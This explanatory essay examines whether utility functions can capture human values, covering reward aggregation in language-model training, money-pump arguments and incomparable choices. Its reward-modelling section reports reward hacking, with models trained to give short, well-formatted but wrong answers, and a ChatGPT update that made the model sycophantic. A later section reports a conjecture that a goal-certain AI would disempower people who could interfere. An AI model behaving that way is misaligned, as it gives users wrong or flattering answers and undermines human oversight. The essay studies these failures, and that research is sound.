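Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had made a similar objection. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A person has to know why landowners wanted control of the air, and not only how strongly they wanted it, to see that high-flying aeroplanes hardly threaten their interests.

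A defender of utility functions can reply that they assign numbers to whole outcomes. If a machine knows how bad flu is for Miriam and how likely she thinks it is, it can calculate what the vaccine is worth to her. That seems right, so the objection is strongest against lists that mix means and ends. De Font-Reaulx also concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, since people can predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. But explaining why someone wants a vaccine does not reduce a parent's love for a child to anything simpler, so the basic values still have to be on the list.

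### Adding scores to train language models

Developers of language models already maximise sums of this kind. During training, a model writes answers, and an algorithm makes answers with high scores more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) contrasts this kind of reward model with those that score several attributes separately, such as correctness and verbosity. Developers then have to combine the separate scores.

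*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the simplest way to combine scores for helpfulness and safety, and suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness. Suppose a risky answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while a cautious one scores 0.1 and 0.8. The risky answer still gets the higher total, 1.8 to 1.7. The guide's alternatives include subtracting a large penalty when safety falls below a threshold, and considering helpfulness only once an answer has passed a safety test.

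Maximising the sum can also favour the components that are easiest to improve. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which score 2 out of a possible 3.

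Their remedy raises the weight of any score that lags behind, fluctuates or stops improving. For one model, average accuracy on three sets of problems was 56% before training, 38% after training with equal weights and 61% with changing weights. Yet the average of all three scores was higher with equal weights, at 75 against 67, so anyone who judged the two versions by the plain sum would have picked the less accurate one. A weaker model did improve with equal weights, from 8% to 16% accuracy, though it reached 19% with changing weights.

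Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded models for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These are the results for a model with four billion parameters:

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22% | 9 |
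| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21% | 9 |
| Only answers both correct and short | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

A low weight on brevity did so little because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. In another test, which rewarded negative answers, the low weight protected this model but not a smaller one.

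Li and colleagues blame the failure on the way developers combine the rewards, since each reward is reasonable by itself. A simpler explanation may be that the sum misdescribes what developers want, because a short wrong answer is no use to them. The successful rule in the last row gives 0 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to a long correct one and 1 to a short correct one, so it contains an interaction in which brevity counts only if the answer is correct. The rule in the row above also contains an interaction but failed, probably because it gives nothing for a long correct answer, which left the model with little to gain from working problems out.

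Similar failures have occurred outside these experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes an agent trained on the sum of its scores for correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, its accuracy began to fall while the total kept rising. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

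A score may also be a poor measure of the attribute it is named after. One experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scored helpfulness by word count, up to 120 words, and added a score for conciseness. These two scores conflict even when a short answer would help the reader most.

Some developers avoid adding scores by training one reward model on both kinds of preference. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. When at least one of the models specialised in a single goal judged correctly, the mixed models did too 57% of the time on tests of helpfulness and 62% of the time on tests of harmlessness. This standard is demanding because two models together usually get more right than either alone, but the mixed models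 also often did worse than the specialised model for the task. Nearly half of the neurons associated with either goal were associated with both, and copying their activity from a specialised model pushed the mixed model towards that model's goal.

### Goals that stay uncertain

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function that ranks every outcome. His argument starts from results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations. One of them concerns four plausible judgements:

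1. Some small population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making those people happier and adding other lives worth living does not make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if its welfare is only slightly above that of the worst-off.
4. Making everyone in an equal population better off is an improvement.

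The last three judgements, applied step by step from the small happy population, imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better. This contradicts the first judgement, so no utility function fits all four. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness.

He proposes that the machine leave some comparisons open. At least two of the four must stay open, because any three would settle the fourth by transitivity. Alternatively, the machine can assign each judgement a probability of being wrong. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so these probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a quarter or more.

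Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful machine that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one will tolerate others unless they threaten a wide range of goals. The effect of uncertainty depends largely on how the machine handles it. Suppose the household assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that savings matter and maximises the probability-weighted average of the two possible utility functions. Its goal is then fixed again, at maximising 20√c + 0.1m. This sum is highest when c is 10,000, the value in the last row of the table, so the assistant stops borrowing there.

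*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes keeping utility functions but making them depend on the situation, the act and the person judging, as well as the outcome. This can remove the contradictions, but it requires far more numbers.

A machine with open comparisons must still choose. If a hospital has one free bed and two patients, leaving the bed empty is also a choice, and probably the worst one. Eckersley admits this difficulty and lists options such as choosing at random, looking for a clearly better act or asking a person, but considers none of them ideal. A machine that uses probabilities could act when one option is ahead by a set margin and otherwise ask. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested something similar in 2007, pointing out that subordinates ask when they doubt that their superior would approve. But the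 machine asks only if it has doubts, so a household assistant that was certain of 2c + m would never ask whether to take out another loan.

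## Must a reasonable person have a utility function?

Eckersley wanted machines to leave some comparisons open, but many decision theorists would call a person who did so irrational. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent has a utility function over whole outcomes, though it need not be a sum. The question is then whether a reasonable person must meet all four conditions. The best-known argument that they must is meant to show that anyone who breaks one can end up paying for something they could have had for free.

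### Money pumps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000, which is contract A. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic would rather have one more step in rank than $500, but would give up two steps for $1,000. They therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean knows this and offers three trades:

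1. The academic pays $20 to swap A for C, which pays much better.
2. They pay $20 to swap C for B, which is more prestigious and pays only a little less.
3. They pay $20 to swap B for A, for the same reason.

The academic now has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over.

An academic who knows about all three trades in advance can avoid this. They would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would only lead back to A with less money. They prefer C to that, so they stop after the first trade. But the dean can change the order of the offers. Suppose the academic may first pay $20 to keep A for good. If they refuse, they may take B, and if they refuse B, they choose between C and A. They would choose C at that point, so the second offer amounts to a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and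 they prefer A even at that price. So they pay $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing B and C.

Older money pumps against people who look ahead had the weakness of assuming that people would go on trusting their own judgement even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a version that doesn't need this assumption, because the pump ends with the academic's first payment.

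The academic might object that "A for $20 when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from "A for $20", and worse than B. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes this finely, no sequence of choices will count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This is much like the test Broome proposed for the goods in a life.

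In the LessWrong discussion *Against utility functions*, one participant objected that stories about money assume people are trying to maximise one thing. The objection is weakened by the fact that the fee can be anything the person cares about, such as an hour of their time. The participant also had trouble finding cycles in real life, since most apparent examples are preferences that change with circumstances. Another participant compared such preferences to those of a robot car built to drive as far as possible, which takes on fuel when its tank is empty but not when it is full.

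The argument against cycles is strong, but a person can avoid cycles without having a utility function. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about how A compares with C has no cycle, yet their preferences aren't transitive. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and for continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. Most of the case for having a utility function therefore depends on completeness.

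### An egg or a wedding album

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either to the other. If they were indifferent, as people are between two pots of ten dollar bills, an extra dollar with either option would settle the choice. But they might still have no preference if a dollar were added to the egg. In that case they have a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

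A simple pump offers the egg's owner the album, then offers to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, and together they lose the owner a dollar. But nothing makes the owner accept both, so Gustafsson builds a stricter version. The owner knows all the offers in advance, and a few dollars never settle the choice between egg and album:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg, which ends the offers.
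2. Otherwise, pay $2 to keep the egg, which also ends them.
3. Otherwise, swap the egg for the album, which also ends them.
4. Otherwise, keep the egg or swap it for the album less $1.

Gustafsson argues that people should avoid a path that could end worse than the alternative and could not end better. If the owner goes on to the fourth offer, they might take the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and they could not get anything they prefer to the album. So they should accept the third offer and get the album. At the second offer, then, they might pay $2 or go on to get the album. Paying $2 is worse than paying $1, and they don't prefer the album to the egg less $1, so they should pay $1 at the start, even though they could have kept the egg without paying anything.

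Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and one who has refused the album will not take the album minus $1. The owner can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg.

The policy never requires people to act against their preferences if their preferences are transitive and they look ahead knowing all the offers. Such people go on only if some later outcome is no worse than what they are giving up. The policy still allows them to choose that outcome, or anything they prefer to it.

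Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice, which makes an egg given up earlier a sunk cost. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when considering them would make someone choose an option they like less. Here the owner has no preference between the remaining options, so they can use the past to choose without ending up with something they like less. Thornley's argument therefore seems stronger.

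Under this policy, each refusal rules out some later choices, so someone who followed it for long enough might end up choosing exactly as if they had a utility function. That function would depend partly on the order in which the offers came.

Thornley argues mainly against the claim, made in writing on AI safety, that theorems show advanced machines must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. Exploitation doesn't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on further assumptions such as the one about sunk costs.

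### Two careers and $1,000 more

The usual argument that people really have such gaps is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies it to a career in corporate law and one in philosophy:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with $1,000 more is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with $1,000 more is still not better than the philosophical one.
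4. So the original careers are not equally good, because an improvement to one of two equally good things makes it the better one.

Perhaps one career is better and we just can't tell. Chang replies with cases in which a person can hardly be mistaken. In *Hard Choices* (2017), someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but they still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. This is good evidence that gaps exist, but weaker evidence that they exist between careers, since people are often wrong about what ten years in a job will be like.

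Many philosophers conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative either. Suppose also that a series of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

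This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) argues that "comparable with" is vague too, and that Chang's defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

On the rival view, associated with Broome, "better" is vague in these cases. The phrase "a better career" may not settle how much interesting work counts against pay. Law is better on some ways of making the phrase exact and philosophy is better on others, so it is neither true nor false that law is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions whether vagueness rules out incomparability, and describes a model that allows both.

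Chang objects that if it were merely vague which option is better, people could settle the question arbitrarily, and hard choices don't feel like that. But whatever the right account of "better" is, a choice can feel hard because either option means losing something important.

A person can still choose sensibly by taking any option, as long as they don't prefer another to it. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) suggests that the three judgements about careers may threaten rational choice only if preferences are complete. Someone with complete preferences would have to be indifferent between philosophy and each version of the legal career, yet prefer one version to the other.

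### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, published a theory without it in 1962. *Money-Pump Arguments* recounts one of his examples, in which someone likes tea better than cocoa and cocoa better than coffee. They prefer cocoa to a lottery between tea and coffee if coffee is likely, and the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but they need not switch at an exact probability. If tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, cocoa might be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The person then prefers the lottery when the chance of tea is above 0.6, prefers cocoa when it is below 0.4, and does not rank the two in between.

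In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general result of this kind. If preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition, a set of utility functions represents them. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

Suppose someone choosing a career is unsure whether to give interest a weight of 0.6 and pay 0.4, or the reverse. One point of pay is worth $10,000 a year:

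| Career | Interest | Pay | Total, interest 0.6 | Total, pay 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 4 | 9.1 | 6.04 | 7.06 |
| Accountancy | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Philosophy and law rank differently under the two sets of weights, and it would take a rise of more than $10,000, not $1,000, to change that. Philosophy ranks above accountancy under both sets, even though accountancy pays more. The same is true for any weights between the two, because the totals change linearly with the weights. A person can therefore leave the weights partly open and still rule options out.

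Someone who switches between the two sets of weights can still lose money. They swap law with the extra $1,000 for philosophy when they use the weights that favour interest, then swap philosophy for law without the $1,000 when they use the others. They are now worse off according to both sets of weights. Thornley's policy prevents the second swap.

Gambles raise a harder problem. Suppose the person could move to a job with 4 more points of pay and 3 fewer of interest, or to one with 4 more points of interest and 3 fewer of pay. Each job scores 0.2 lower than their present one under one set of weights and 1.2 higher under the other, so they don't prefer either job to their present one. But a coin toss between the two jobs raises the expected total by 0.5 under both sets. They should therefore prefer the toss to their present job, even though they won't prefer either result to it.

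This breaks negative dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both negative dominance and independence.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a similar conflict to argue against incomparability. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable. One coin toss decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. A second toss makes both people artists with an extra $1,000 each, or makes both bankers. The second toss gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. Yet neither of its results is better than either result of the first toss.

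They acknowledge that defenders of incomparability can give up negative dominance, and that this is most natural for those who think the comparison is vague. Such a person can say that the toss between jobs is better whatever the exact weights are, but not which job would be the improvement. That seems reasonable, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks the jobs can't be compared at all.

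### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Someone could accept that people's actual preferences are inconsistent or incomplete, but argue that errors hide consistent underlying preferences. Many behavioural economists reason this way when they advise governments. They try to work out what people would choose with full information, attention and self-control.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this view in 2016 for picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a customer takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Perfect attention and self-control wouldn't determine which one they should want. Psychology gives no reason to expect that a person free of errors would want the same dessert in both cases.

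The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. He is right about cases where we can identify a mistake without appealing to consistency. For example, the students who chose the longer trial in cold water chose all the pain of the shorter one plus some more. We have no similar way to tell which of the customer's two choices was a mistake, so we would be guessing if we picked one.

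Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. This leaves cake and fruit unranked, much as a set of utility functions does. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman go further and defend an "inclusive" rationality that doesn't require the standard consistency conditions. Fumagalli (2025) examines this theory critically in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*.

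Participants in *Against utility functions* argued about a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in one. One thought he always wants both intimacy and freedom but notices only the one he lacks. On this view, his values are stable, but he doesn't know how to satisfy them. Another asked how anyone could tell this from a real wish to alternate, as people alternate between sleeping and waking. The suggested answer was to talk to him and see whether he is content with the pattern. His answer may show whether he needs help, but it wouldn't show that he has a complete ranking.

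### Helping someone who has no utility function

In the 2009 thread, Yudkowsky accepted that utility functions may describe people badly, but asked how anyone can "help" a person who doesn't have one. *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function* responded by telling readers to construct one by imagining whole histories of the world, asking which would be good news, and checking their answers against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

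Someone in the thread proposed a much weaker requirement. Suppose a person is choosing between A and B, and you know that their preferences will stay complete and transitive if you also offer C. Then offering C helps them, or at least does no harm. You don't need to know anything else about their beliefs or values to conclude this.

Complete and transitive preferences over three options can always be written as a utility function, so this person does have a small one. The reply shows that helping them doesn't require a function that covers everything they might ever care about. The reply also holds only if offering C doesn't change how they rank A and B, and decoy options can change such rankings. People also sometimes choose badly because they are misinformed, and then an extra option can hurt them.

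If a set of utility functions represents a person's values, their preferences don't even need to be complete. An employer who pays the lawyer $1,000 more helps them under either set of weights, but a friend who pushes them into philosophy helps them under one set and harms them under the other. The friend would do better to find them an opening in philosophy and let them decide whether to take it.
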